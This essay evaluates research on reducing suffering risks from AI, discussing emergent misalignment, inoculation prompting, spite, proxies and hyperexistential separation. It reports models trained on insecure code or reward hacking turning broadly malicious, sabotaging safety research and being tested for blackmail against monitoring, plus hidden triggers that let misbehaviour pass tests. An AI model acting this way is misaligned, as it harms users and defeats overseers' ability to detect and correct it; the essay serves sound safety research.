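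Each of these decisions looks reasonable. It is better to find a flaw in a proposal before a company adopts it, and a group with too few researchers should look for more. CLR has also done more than prepare. It has begun testing whether AI models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, and its earlier work on emergent misalignment helped produce a training method that developers can use now. Still, a series of reasonable delays can add up to too long a wait, and donors could fairly ask CLR what would make it go to the companies.

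### Learning first when time may be short

The argument for acting soon conflicts with the argument for learning first, because the sooner the decisive period for shaping AI comes, the less likely researchers are to finish in time. Baumann frames the choice as whether we can "pass the buck" to our successors, and says it depends on whether we soon expect a pivotal event, such as values locking in.

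Forecasts of advanced AI differ too much to settle this. Suppose the decisive period is equally likely to be near or distant, and an answer has a 20% chance of arriving in time if it is near and 90% if it is distant. The average is 55%, so the 70%-accurate study is worth only 0.1 units after its cost. A quicker study that costs 0.5 units, is 65% accurate and has an 80% chance of arriving in time would be worth 0.7 units. People who take short timelines seriously should therefore prefer quick answers to narrow questions over a thorough theory of s-risks. CRS's open-ended programme makes more sense if the decisive period is distant, but CRS's movement would then have to survive until that period arrives.

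Researchers could also sort questions by when someone needs the answer. *Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on AI strategy, argues that AI will eventually give people far more capacity for strategy research. Its rough guess is that this capacity will be 100 times greater in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. The essay therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on decisions people will have to make before then. It says that many questions about space governance, AI welfare and making deals with advanced AI can wait, and all of these topics matter for s-risks. It still recommends a little work on such questions in case the help from AI doesn't arrive.

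One commenter on the essay replied that uncertainty about future help makes this a weaker reason to wait. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do over 100 times as much work on a question, working on it today loses only about half its value, and at 90% it loses about nine-tenths. The best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best on another, so a question with a 50% chance of being taken over by AI could still be the best one to work on. The commenter doubted that the chance would often exceed 90%, because outsiders might not have access to the best AI systems, or might need the answer early enough to persuade others. The essay's defence was that a technological leap large enough to matter would probably bring plenty of help with strategy first.

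Movement building is harder to put off than analysis. Another commenter pointed out that building coalitions and spreading well-informed views take time, however quickly AI can produce analysis. Someone who starts learning about s-risks only after AI systems are writing good analyses may lack the contacts or reputation to get a company to act on that work. This favours recruiting a few people now who could use the answers later, even if it makes sense to leave some of the questions to AI.

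AI assistance could also ease the conflict by making research faster and more accurate. Taylor and Cook expected companies to put plenty of effort into AI research engineers but to neglect assistants for conceptual and strategic questions. CLR is now building a benchmark to measure how well AI models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements. People will need tests like this before they rely on AI for such questions, because early systems could bury researchers in convincing but worthless work, as the essay warns. Only researchers who already know what a good answer looks like can develop these tests, so some of the research has to be done before AI can assist with the rest.

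## What evidence is there that any intervention works?

Nobody has outcome data on attempts to reduce s-risks, because the outcomes lie in the future and nothing like them has ever happened. Researchers also can't compare a world where people worked on s-risks with one where nobody did, the way a vaccine trial compares infections among people who did and didn't receive the vaccine.

An evaluation could still measure nearer-term effects. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) could compare the later careers of its summer fellows with those of applicants it narrowly turned down. This would be a quasi-experiment, which imitates a controlled trial without assigning people at random. In its review of 2025, CLR reports papers, career calls and a fellowship, but gives no comparison group for any of them. It had only four fellows that year, so a comparison would take a long time to show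 anything.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on language models. Researchers can train a model in a way that makes it behave badly, apply a remedy, and measure how often it still behaves badly.

### Narrow training and broad malice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, in a collaboration that included CLR, first demonstrated emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Some of its answers to questions unrelated to code then contained praise for Nazis, lies about facts or dangerous medical advice.

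*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's two control conditions. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley's team suggested that the model became generally malicious because only a malicious assistant would secretly give users unsafe code.

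The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. The original team reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that this figure comes from eight questions the team selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts. Training GPT-4o on insecure code raised misalignment by 13 percentage points on these prompts and by 23 points on a separate test of deception. They also trained 12 openly available models twice each. Only two became misaligned both times, and three more did once. The two that did so both times each had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and across all the models the effect tended to grow with size (correlation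 0.67).

Training data need not be malicious to cause broad misalignment. CLR researchers contributed to a follow-up that fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking (getting a high score through a trick, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem). This also produced broad misalignment, though Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller models. CLR even got the effect from data that only expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported misaligned answers at rates of 26.8% to 34.5% in models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material.

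Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, so the effect is real, but it is far from universal. A reported rate means little unless the reader knows which model was tested and which questions it was asked.

### A remedy: inoculation prompting

CLR led the work on one remedy, inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example, the model still often learned to write in capitals but answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

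They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples of insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. Misaligned answers became much rarer in all three cases, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 20% to about 3% in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The instruction had to describe the problem. A similar instruction about writing code for users, which didn't mention errors, failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

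Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently published the same idea in the same month, in *Inoculation Prompting*. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, worked mostly with small models and tried to prevent reward hacking, flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading clue. The better instructions reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings and largely preserved the useful skill. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally prevented more of it afterwards. But the wording could matter a great deal. One instruction meant to prevent flattery told the model to "behave" as though the user's solution were right, and became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

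In both papers, the models learned by imitating answers supplied to them. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. Anthropic tested inoculation during reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to reward hack on these tasks went on to sabotage safety research, and that inoculation was the most reliable remedy Anthropic tried. The inoculated models still cheated on the coding tasks but did not become misaligned more broadly.

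Attempts to replicate this outside Anthropic have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, repeating the training five times in each condition. Their tests of the trained models included whether a model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Inoculated models scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Jose had worked on CLR's paper, so this wasn't a fully independent check. An earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation, but misalignment was uncommon in most of their tests, so a benefit would have been hard to detect.

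### What the remedy leaves behind

An inoculated model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the model its name in the format used for those 90 answers, it said it was Hitler 31% of the time. They inoculated ten more models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of these, the rate was 1% or lower. But repeating the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and some models said they were Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

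Other remedies had the same weakness. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions when a fifth of its training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when Dubiński and colleagues asked for a format that resembled code. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class.

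The problem may be smaller in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use, where models learn from their own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own inoculated answers rather than another model's, the original instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, down from 21.6%, and similar instructions produced no misaligned answers. A comparable change did not substantially help Qwen3-32B.

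Later work found the same weakness in a variant that moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every prompt that resembled the training instructions still raised misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation instruction produces. This result might help developers find dangerous prompts before users do.

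Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could inoculate a model in advance, so that the protection would survive later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

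The researchers' checks suggested that the documents had worked, but they increased the misalignment they were supposed to prevent. In a separate test, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views influenced what the model learned later. Early training can therefore have a predictable, lasting effect, but Jose and Stastny think this is harder when the training has to override an association the model already has.

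### Does competition make models spiteful?

CLR also wants to prevent spite, because a spiteful AI might harm others even when doing so also harms itself. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. One of its suggestions is to reduce training in which developers select the highest-scoring agent, since such competition might reward spite.

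CLR has investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games leads to spite. In these games the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. CLR had not published the results when it wrote its review of 2025.

The games themselves can't show whether a model has become spiteful. If two players divide 10 points, a player who takes 7 leaves the other with 3, whether the aim was to gain points or to deprive the opponent of them. To tell these motives apart, researchers could offer the trained model a choice between 5 points for each player, and 4 for itself and none for the other. A selfish model would choose the first option, and a sufficiently spiteful one the second. (These scores are invented, as are the numbers in later examples unless a source is given.)

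The related paper *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning with several agents made language models opportunistic, although they had been inclined to cooperate beforehand. The trained models could exploit even advanced commercial systems. A different training algorithm steered models towards cooperation while making them hard to exploit. This shows that the way developers train models to interact can change their social behaviour. However, the result concerns selfishness, and opportunists harm others only when they benefit from doing so.

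Developers may have good reasons to use competitive training anyway. *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, used zero-sum games to improve reasoning. If such training does produce spite, a warning could be useful, but developers would have to weigh it against the gain in performance.

CLR is not confident that anyone can reduce spite in misaligned AI systems, and considers attempts to do so only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". One danger is that rivals might offer worse deals to an aligned AI they see as less spiteful, though CLR expects this effect to be small.

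### From a laboratory result to fewer s-risks

Inoculation prompting has more evidence behind it than any intervention targeting spite, so it is a good example for tracing how a laboratory result might reduce s-risks. The table lists what else would have to be true for that to happen.

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The remedy works in more capable systems | Some, from Anthropic's production training, but not from systems much more capable than today's |
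| Developers adopt it | Good for Anthropic |
| They would not have found it anyway | Mostly against |
| The disposition matters for extreme outcomes | Theoretical arguments only |
| Nothing backfires | Incomplete, with some warning signs |

Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that larger models may need inoculation more, but not that it will work better in them. Nobody has tested inoculation on a system able to recognise its training and resist it. Some prompts also restore the bad behaviour, which is a worry because a powerful system would meet far more situations than any test covers.

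Adoption is the link with the clearest evidence. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used inoculation in production training. The method requires little more than adding text to prompts, which may have made it easier to adopt.

There is little reason to think CLR's contribution was necessary, because a team that included Anthropic researchers published the same technique in the same month. Developers can also stop training earlier, which would have prevented emergent misalignment in five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found it, while preserving at least 90% of the skill the model was learning.

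There is no experimental evidence that the disposition would decide whether an extreme outcome happens. Researchers measure emergent misalignment by asking models questions such as how to make a quick buck, and Dubiński and colleagues give a sexist remark about women as an example of a misaligned answer. A model that gives such answers might also be willing to torture digital minds for revenge, but the tests don't show this. A commenter on CLR's post about spite cites a study of 1,261 people in which spite correlated strongly with psychopathy (0.74) and sadism (0.59). Suppressing one malicious trait in an AI system might suppress the others if these traits also correlate in AI systems, but human psychology is only weak evidence that they do.

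The remedy could backfire if a clean test result led developers to trust a model that still had a hidden trigger. They might then give it more power than they would have given a model that misbehaved openly.

Suppose inoculation removes 85% of the misaligned behaviour, as the fall from 20% to 3% implies. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that this holds in advanced systems, a 10% chance that developers would have adopted neither this remedy nor an equally good one without CLR, and that dispositions of this kind account for 2% of expected suffering from s-risks. If the reduction in suffering is proportional, CLR's work reduces expected suffering by

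0.85 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00085, or about 0.09%.

A reduction of 0.09% could be very valuable if s-risks are as large as proponents of this work fear. But if false confidence in the treated models raised expected suffering by 0.1%, the work would do more harm than good. Of these numbers, only the 85% comes from an experiment, which used a small model. Better experiments could make the 85% more precise and still leave us unsure whether the 2% should be 20% or 0.02%.

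### Moral and institutional change in the past

Nobody can test a worldwide change in moral values in a laboratory, so the case for broad interventions relies more on history. The campaign against slavery is an encouraging example. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire, after decades of campaigning. A practice that had seemed normal became a crime and has remained one.

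The campaigners' contribution is harder to determine. Historians have long disagreed about the relative importance of moral campaigning, economic interests and resistance by enslaved people. Even if campaigners were decisive, they had advantages that advocates for digital minds would lack. Formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano could describe what had happened to them, and readers could recognise them as fellow human beings.

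Studying only famous successes can also make a strategy look better than it is. Suppose 8 of 10 successful movements organised mass petitions. If 80 of 100 failed movements also did, about 9% of movements succeeded whether or not they used petitions. If only 20 of the failures used them, the success rate was about 29% with petitions and 2% without. The successes alone are compatible with petitions being useless or very effective, so a historian would have to examine the failures as well.

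Reforms don't always last. In the United States, a large and determined movement won a constitutional amendment prohibiting the sale of alcohol, about as secure a legal victory as the country allows. The ban took effect in 1920, and the country repealed the amendment in 1933. Advocates who hope to lock in concern for all sentient beings should study reversals like this as closely as they study the abolition of slavery.

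The cage-free egg campaigns are better evidence that advocacy can work on behalf of beings that cannot speak for themselves, because they changed how companies treat hens. But those changes are recent, and they don't show that people's concern for hens will persist or extend to artificial minds. History gives good reason to think that organised people can change laws and attitudes, but it is much weaker evidence on whether they can steer such changes over centuries.

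### How far ahead can people forecast?

The research Tarsney cites on expert predictions is discouraging for anyone who has to foresee the distant effects of a campaign or policy. S-risks are also harder to forecast than most political events because they are rare, unprecedented and far off.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance of happening this century. If the true chance of each is 3%, three will happen on average, but there is a 42% chance that two or fewer will. The forecaster could therefore understate every risk threefold and still look reasonably accurate at the end of the century. An estimate of the probability of an s-risk is even harder to check, because there may be only one event to observe.

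Choosing an intervention also requires a forecast of what would happen without it. Only one of these two futures will occur, so even a forecaster who lived to see the result couldn't compare them. In short-term work, researchers can compare treated and untreated groups, as they do with models in a laboratory, but nobody can do this with a civilisation.

The poor accuracy of long-range forecasts counts most against plans that depend on a particular sequence of political events, and less against a change to AI training whose immediate effects developers can check within weeks. But claiming that the change reduces s-risks still requires predicting which dispositions will matter when AI systems are far more powerful.

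### What the missing evidence implies

A lack of outcome data is evidence against an intervention only if a successful one should have produced some by now. An intervention that will one day prevent an s-risk would have produced no outcome data so far, and neither would one that will achieve nothing. Someone who gave a project a 10% chance of working before considering the missing data should therefore still give it 10%.

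They don't provide any reason to raise the estimate either, and it should start low even for interventions with a convincing rationale. A project has to succeed at several steps that nobody has tested, and Jose and Stastny's documents show how a carefully designed measure can fail after passing its initial checks.

Laboratory results should change these estimates, because experiments can support an intervention or count against it. The successful tests of inoculation make it more plausible that developers can control how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others, but the hidden triggers make it less plausible that they can remove that behaviour altogether. If CLR's spite experiments showed that competitive training doesn't make models spiteful, even in large models and across many games, there would be less reason to spend money on changing that training.

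## How can progress be measured without outcomes?

Groups that work on s-risks have to decide every year which projects to continue, although they will never see whether they prevented anything. They therefore need proxies, which are things they can observe in place of the real goal. Doctors, for example, can't see which strokes they prevented, but they can track blood pressure, and trials have shown that lowering it makes strokes less common. People who choose proxies for s-risks have no such trials and must rely on arguments about causes.

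### From risk factors to protective factors

These arguments usually start from risk factors, conditions that make many s-risks more likely or more severe. Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, takes the idea from disaster planning. Poor governance may not cause a disaster, but it can increase the damage by hampering the response. Researchers who look for such factors don't have to guess which scenario will happen.

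Ajantaival suggests turning risk factors into their opposites, protective factors that people can promote. His reasons are partly psychological. Preventing s-risks is an abstract task that never ends and may leave nothing to show for success, while people are more easily motivated by something they can build and finish. He looks for proxies that motivate people, attract support from those with other goals, and are measurable. His main list has five:

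- **Capacity building:** a larger movement with more knowledge and resources and a healthy culture.
- **Concern for suffering:** more priority and more of society's resources for preventing it.
- **Cooperation:** more willingness and ability to reach compromises that benefit everyone.
- **Worst-case AI safety:** AI systems that are less likely to cause s-risks even when things go badly, for example in an escalating conflict.
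- **Safeguards against malevolence:** limits on the harm that sadistic, vengeful or psychopathic people can do.

Ajantaival warns that there is no clear consensus on which proxies are best and that the list may omit better ones. He also says that no set of proxies will fully match the real goal, so people should avoid pursuing a proxy too single-mindedly.

He doesn't say how to measure any of the five, and his criteria can conflict. A movement's members are easy to count, but outsiders have little reason to care how many there are. Many people could support "optimally inclusive moral concern", another of his suggestions, but it is hard to say what would count as a 10% improvement. Restating a risk factor as a positive goal can also change what people measure. For instance, counting new safeguards against malevolent leaders doesn't show that fewer such leaders gain power.

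### How risk factors compound

Risk factors can make each other worse. Ajantaival quotes an example from Baumann in which polarisation helps a malevolent person gain power, the resulting dictatorship obstructs efforts to prevent s-risks, and advanced technology multiplies the harm. Ajantaival concludes that it is better to keep many risk factors at fairly safe levels than to try to eliminate any one of them.

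That doesn't follow from compounding alone. Suppose three risk factors each stand at 10, and one unit of effort halves any one of them (numbers in this section are invented unless a source is given). With three units, we could halve each factor once, leaving all three at 5, or halve one factor three times, leaving it at 1.25 and the others at 10.

| What an s-risk requires | Risk now | Halve each factor once | Halve one factor three times |
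|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors (multiply all three) | 1,000 | 125 | 125 |
| Any two factors (multiply each pair, then add) | 300 | 75 | 125 |

If an s-risk requires all three factors, concentrating effort on one factor is as good as spreading it across all three, and eliminating any one factor would remove the risk completely. Spreading the effort is better if different combinations of factors can cause different s-risks, which seems likely, or if each further reduction in the same factor is harder to achieve.

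Compounding also makes a single risk factor hard to interpret on its own. In the second row, halving one factor lowers the risk by 100. If the other two factors stood at 2 instead of 10, the same change would lower the risk by only 20. Someone who tracked only malevolence would record equal progress in both cases.

### What organisations track

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) decided in 2019 to judge itself by "deliberately vague performance questions", an approach inspired by the charity evaluator GiveWell. One question was whether it had made research progress that helps reduce s-risks. Staff answer the questions themselves and list what the organisation did that year.

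The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) admitted that it had produced less written research in 2019 than it intended. In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR counted twelve research reports as output but said that its best candidate interventions were either indirect or not robust, which a count of reports would not have shown.

The reviews also report how participants rated CLR's events. At a 2019 workshop, 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI labs rated the content 4.3 out of 5. They estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. This estimate takes the alternative into account, but people who have just enjoyed a workshop may overrate its value. In a 2021 survey, all the fellows who responded gave the highest possible rating for how glad they were to have taken part. Such ratings can help improve a programme, but they provide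 little evidence about its effect on s-risks.

CLR's annual reviews give these figures for its summer fellowship:

| Year | Fellows | Fellows CLR then hired |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 | at least 4 |
| 2021 | 14 | 3 |
| 2023 | 10 | not given |
| 2025 | 4 | 1 |

Two measures of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) fellowship conflicted in 2025, when applications reached a record but the number of fellows was the lowest in the table. According to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, 67 people applied for the first fellowship, and CLR regarded the resulting hires and grants as a good sign that the programme had succeeded. But CLR partly controls these outcomes. Of the seven former fellows profiled in CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship*, three went on to jobs at CLR and two received grants from its fund.

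Research by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has had some outside scrutiny. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted one of its papers in 2021, and OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up its work on emergent misalignment. In 2020 CLR planned to have outside experts assess the quality and impact of its work through surveys, interviews and close reading of selected outputs. A year later it said that it had lacked the capacity to do this and was not evaluating its research systematically, and that its unusual priorities made evaluation difficult. CLR's review of 2025 doesn't mention such an evaluation.

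An outside evaluator may still rely on the organisation's own judgement. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) looked at ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe. The reviewer, who was not an expert, was inclined to trust ALLFED's view that its work was valuable. Few people outside the field know s-risk research well enough to judge it, so its evaluators could easily do the same.

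### Three tests for a proxy

Anyone choosing a proxy should ask whether it moves with the goal, whether it would have moved anyway, and whether it can improve while the goal gets worse. A simple formula connects these questions:

progress = (observed change − change that would have happened anyway) × effect on the goal per unit of change

Suppose the field grows by 20 people, 15 of whom would have joined without a particular training programme, and each extra person cuts expected suffering by 0.01%. The programme is then responsible for a cut of 0.05%, not the 0.2% from all 20 people. If the people it attracts do more harm than good, faster growth increases expected suffering.

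An example from medicine shows that a proxy can improve while the goal gets worse. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors gave some patients drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did so, but a trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took them were more likely to die.

The table applies the three tests to four possible proxies for s-risk work.

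| Proxy | Moves with the goal? | Would have moved anyway? | Can improve while the goal gets worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Weakly | Often | Yes, if the findings help people cause harm |
| People in the field | Probably, if they do good work | Partly | Yes, if newcomers act recklessly |
| Adoption by AI companies | Only if the measure works | Likely for cheap measures | Yes, if it creates false confidence |
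| Measured malice in models | Unclear for future models | Experiments can partly answer this | Yes, if the malice becomes hidden |

Taylor and Cook aimed to give CLR a reputation by the end of 2025 as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risks, and citations are a reasonable measure of that. But other researchers may cite a paper because its result is surprising or useful for ordinary AI safety. Citations also miss unpublished work. Jesse Clifton, then CLR's executive director, wrote that most of its 2023 work on preventing conflict through better bargaining was not public. A donor who counted citations would favour CLR's experiments on language models over its bargaining research, even if the bargaining research did more to reduce s-risks.

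Clifton wanted to increase "quality-weighted work on s-risks", which is a better target than the number of people in the field. However, choosing the weights requires judging quality, which is the original problem. Finding out how many people would have joined the field anyway is more practical. CLR could pool several years of fellows and compare them with applicants who narrowly missed out. Suppose it followed 60 people in each group and found that 30% of the fellows and 10% of the applicants now work on s-risks. If the fellowship made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

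Adoption by AI companies is closer to the goal because only the companies can install many of the proposed safeguards. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes a planned pitch asking technical staff at these companies to take low-effort steps that keep safe Pareto improvements, which are less damaging ways of bargaining, available to AI systems. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what really matters. He suggests an exception for that situation.

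If a company added the exception, CLR could count this as a success. But DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, so the exception might change nothing. He argues that the stakes are high enough to justify raising the probability further. He also considers the added risk of misalignment minimal. But any exception to a ban on changing values gives a misaligned AI something to exploit, and counting adoptions would not show whether an AI had exploited it.

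Measurements of malicious tendencies do best on the second test, because researchers can train otherwise identical models with and without a remedy. Comparing the models shows whether the remedy reduced the tendency, but not whether another team would soon have discovered the same remedy. It is also unclear whether reducing the measured tendency reduces s-risks. Clifton and DiGiovanni both question how much we can learn from current models about the later systems that matter most for s-risks.

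### When a proxy becomes a target

The third test becomes more important once people start working towards the proxy itself. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers may spend their time on exam technique, which makes the results a worse guide to what pupils know.

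Safety tests seem to have the same weakness, since some inoculated models misbehaved only after certain prompts. Suppose that 10% of the training methods a developer might try remove a malicious tendency, 30% hide it from the test, and 60% leave it visible. If the developer tries one method at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing with a hidden tendency. If the developer keeps trying methods until a model passes, that chance rises to 75%, because methods that hide the tendency are three times as common as methods that remove it.

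The test is still somewhat useful, because the chance that the tendency is gone has risen from 10% to 25%. But the developer no longer gets a warning from failed tests, and every model it releases now looks safe. Whether people are better off depends on how much more dangerous a malicious tendency is when it is hidden.

One partial remedy is to keep some tests secret and use them only once, on the final model. If those tests include unfamiliar prompts, they might expose a tendency that the developer's own tests missed. But if the developer sees the results and tries again, the secret tests become targets too.

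Research groups face similar pressures when donors reward a single number. A group that needs citations has a reason to choose fashionable topics, and one that needs companies to adopt its proposals has a reason to propose things they already planned to do. CLR's vague questions are harder to game, but they leave staff more room to judge their own work generously. Using several proxies with different weaknesses helps because a project is less likely to look good on all of them by accident. Having outsiders check the answers would help more.

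### Do shared goals make the work more credible?

Ajantaival hopes that common-ground proxies will increase people's collective ability to reduce s-risks without requiring everyone to prioritize s-risks. Shared goals also make the work easier to defend. Someone who finds s-risks far-fetched can still agree that there should be less fanaticism and fewer sadistic leaders, and can check whether a project achieved this. If the theory behind s-risks is wrong, the project may still have done some good.

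But progress on a shared goal doesn't show that a focus on s-risks added anything. Suppose a group persuades rival AI companies to exchange more safety information. That is decent evidence that it promoted cooperation, but a group that had never heard of s-risks might have done the same. Although the motive makes no difference to anyone the project protects, it matters to a donor deciding whether to fund a specialised group, because other funders may already support similar work.

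More specific proxies would help such a donor. For example, CLR plans to test whether AI models can recognise a safe Pareto improvement from a definition. People who don't worry about catastrophic bargaining failures have little reason to run these tests, so progress on them would be easier to credit to groups like CLR. DiGiovanni wants to concentrate on unambiguous mistakes, which outsiders could verify whatever they think of s-risks. They would still have to accept a good deal of theory before concluding that fewer mistakes mean less suffering.

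A group could make a shared proxy more informative by writing down, before each project starts, what it would do differently if it cared only about general AI safety. If it rarely found a difference, its donors would mostly be paying for general safety work.

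## Does dedicated work add anything to mainstream AI safety?

Most AI safety research tries to stop advanced AI from killing people or permanently taking power from them. Much of it might also make s-risks less likely, so donors could reasonably ask why anyone should work on s-risks separately. The answer depends partly on whether preventing s-risks raises technical questions that ordinary safety research leaves out. It also depends on who should study them, since alignment researchers could work on them without help from s-risk specialists.

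### What ordinary safety research may leave out

Someone who only wants to prevent extinction has little reason to care how an AI fails. If an AI quickly kills everyone instead of keeping billions of minds in torment, the difference saves no lives, but it is most of what matters to someone worried about s-risks. This is why Gloor's proposal to shape misaligned AI doesn't depend on alignment succeeding.

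Companies may also skip safeguards that matter mainly for s-risks. DiGiovanni points out that developers racing to build the first general AI have an incentive to neglect measures that prevent unlikely worst cases but don't improve average performance at useful work. Suppose one safeguard cuts the chance of extinction from 5% to 4%, and another cuts the chance of a future full of torment from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. (Numbers in this section are invented unless a source is given.) A company with time for only one would probably choose the first. But for someone who considers such a future 1,000 times as bad as extinction, the second does nine times as much good.

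Some errors may also go unnoticed unless somebody looks for them. The reversed score at OpenAI was obvious from the model's output, but a company with no interest in digital minds would have no reason to check whether its AI could correctly identify which ones can suffer.

### Keeping an AI's goals far from the worst ones

One of the safeguards Gloor proposes, hyperexistential separation, comes from Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning that AI could kill everyone. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he describes a hyperexistential risk as a fate worse than death, meaning any AI that produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be far from any design that would produce such an outcome, so that no small error could turn it into one.

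Suppose engineers built an AI to maximize V, a function that scores every possible future by everything people value. If an error turned V into −V, the AI would pursue the future people most want to avoid. Anyone who wanted to extort something from the AI could also use V to find the most effective threat.

An obvious remedy is to add a decoy, W, to the AI's goals. Under W, the worst thing that could exist is a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. The table shows how the AI would score four futures with and without the decoy. The last column shows a different remedy, which gives death and everything worse than death the same score.

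| Future | V | V + W | Same score for death and worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minds suffer on a vast scale | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and marked paper fills the universe | 0 | −1,000,000 | 0 |

After a sign error, the AI seeks the future with the lowest score. If the score depends only on V, the measure of what we value, that future contains vast suffering. Adding a decoy that gives marked paper an even lower score leads the AI to fill the universe with marked paper instead, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

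Yudkowsky argues that the decoy would fail because nobody would make the marked paper if the AI didn't hate it. A capable AI would realise this, and could best prevent the paper by building a successor that doesn't care about it, leaving the successor without a decoy. He suggests choosing something harmless that would occasionally happen anyway, so that building such a successor wouldn't prevent it. The AI should also care about the decoy only enough to make a small effort to prevent it, or it would neglect everything else.

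His deeper solution is to withhold a full description of human values from early AI systems. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators hadn't approved. The people who label its training examples could put death and everything worse under one label, as in the last column. A sign error would then leave the AI indifferent among the three bad futures. It would presumably choose the easiest, which is unlikely to involve keeping anyone alive to suffer.

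Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can keep an AI's design far from one that would cause extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. He thinks they have a better chance of staying well away from designs that would cause a fate worse than death, because that is a much narrower target and requires the AI to single out something specific.

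Language models make this harder because they learn from human writing, which describes in detail what people dread. Developers can't easily keep that knowledge out, so they would have to stop it from shaping the model's goals, and emergent misalignment suggests that a small change can turn a helpful character into a malicious one. The single label, which ranks torment as no worse than death, makes an AI safer if the sign of its objective flips, but it also gives the AI no special reason to avoid causing torment as a side effect. Operators would have to prevent such incidental s-risks by restricting what the AI may do.

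### Making failed bargains less harmful

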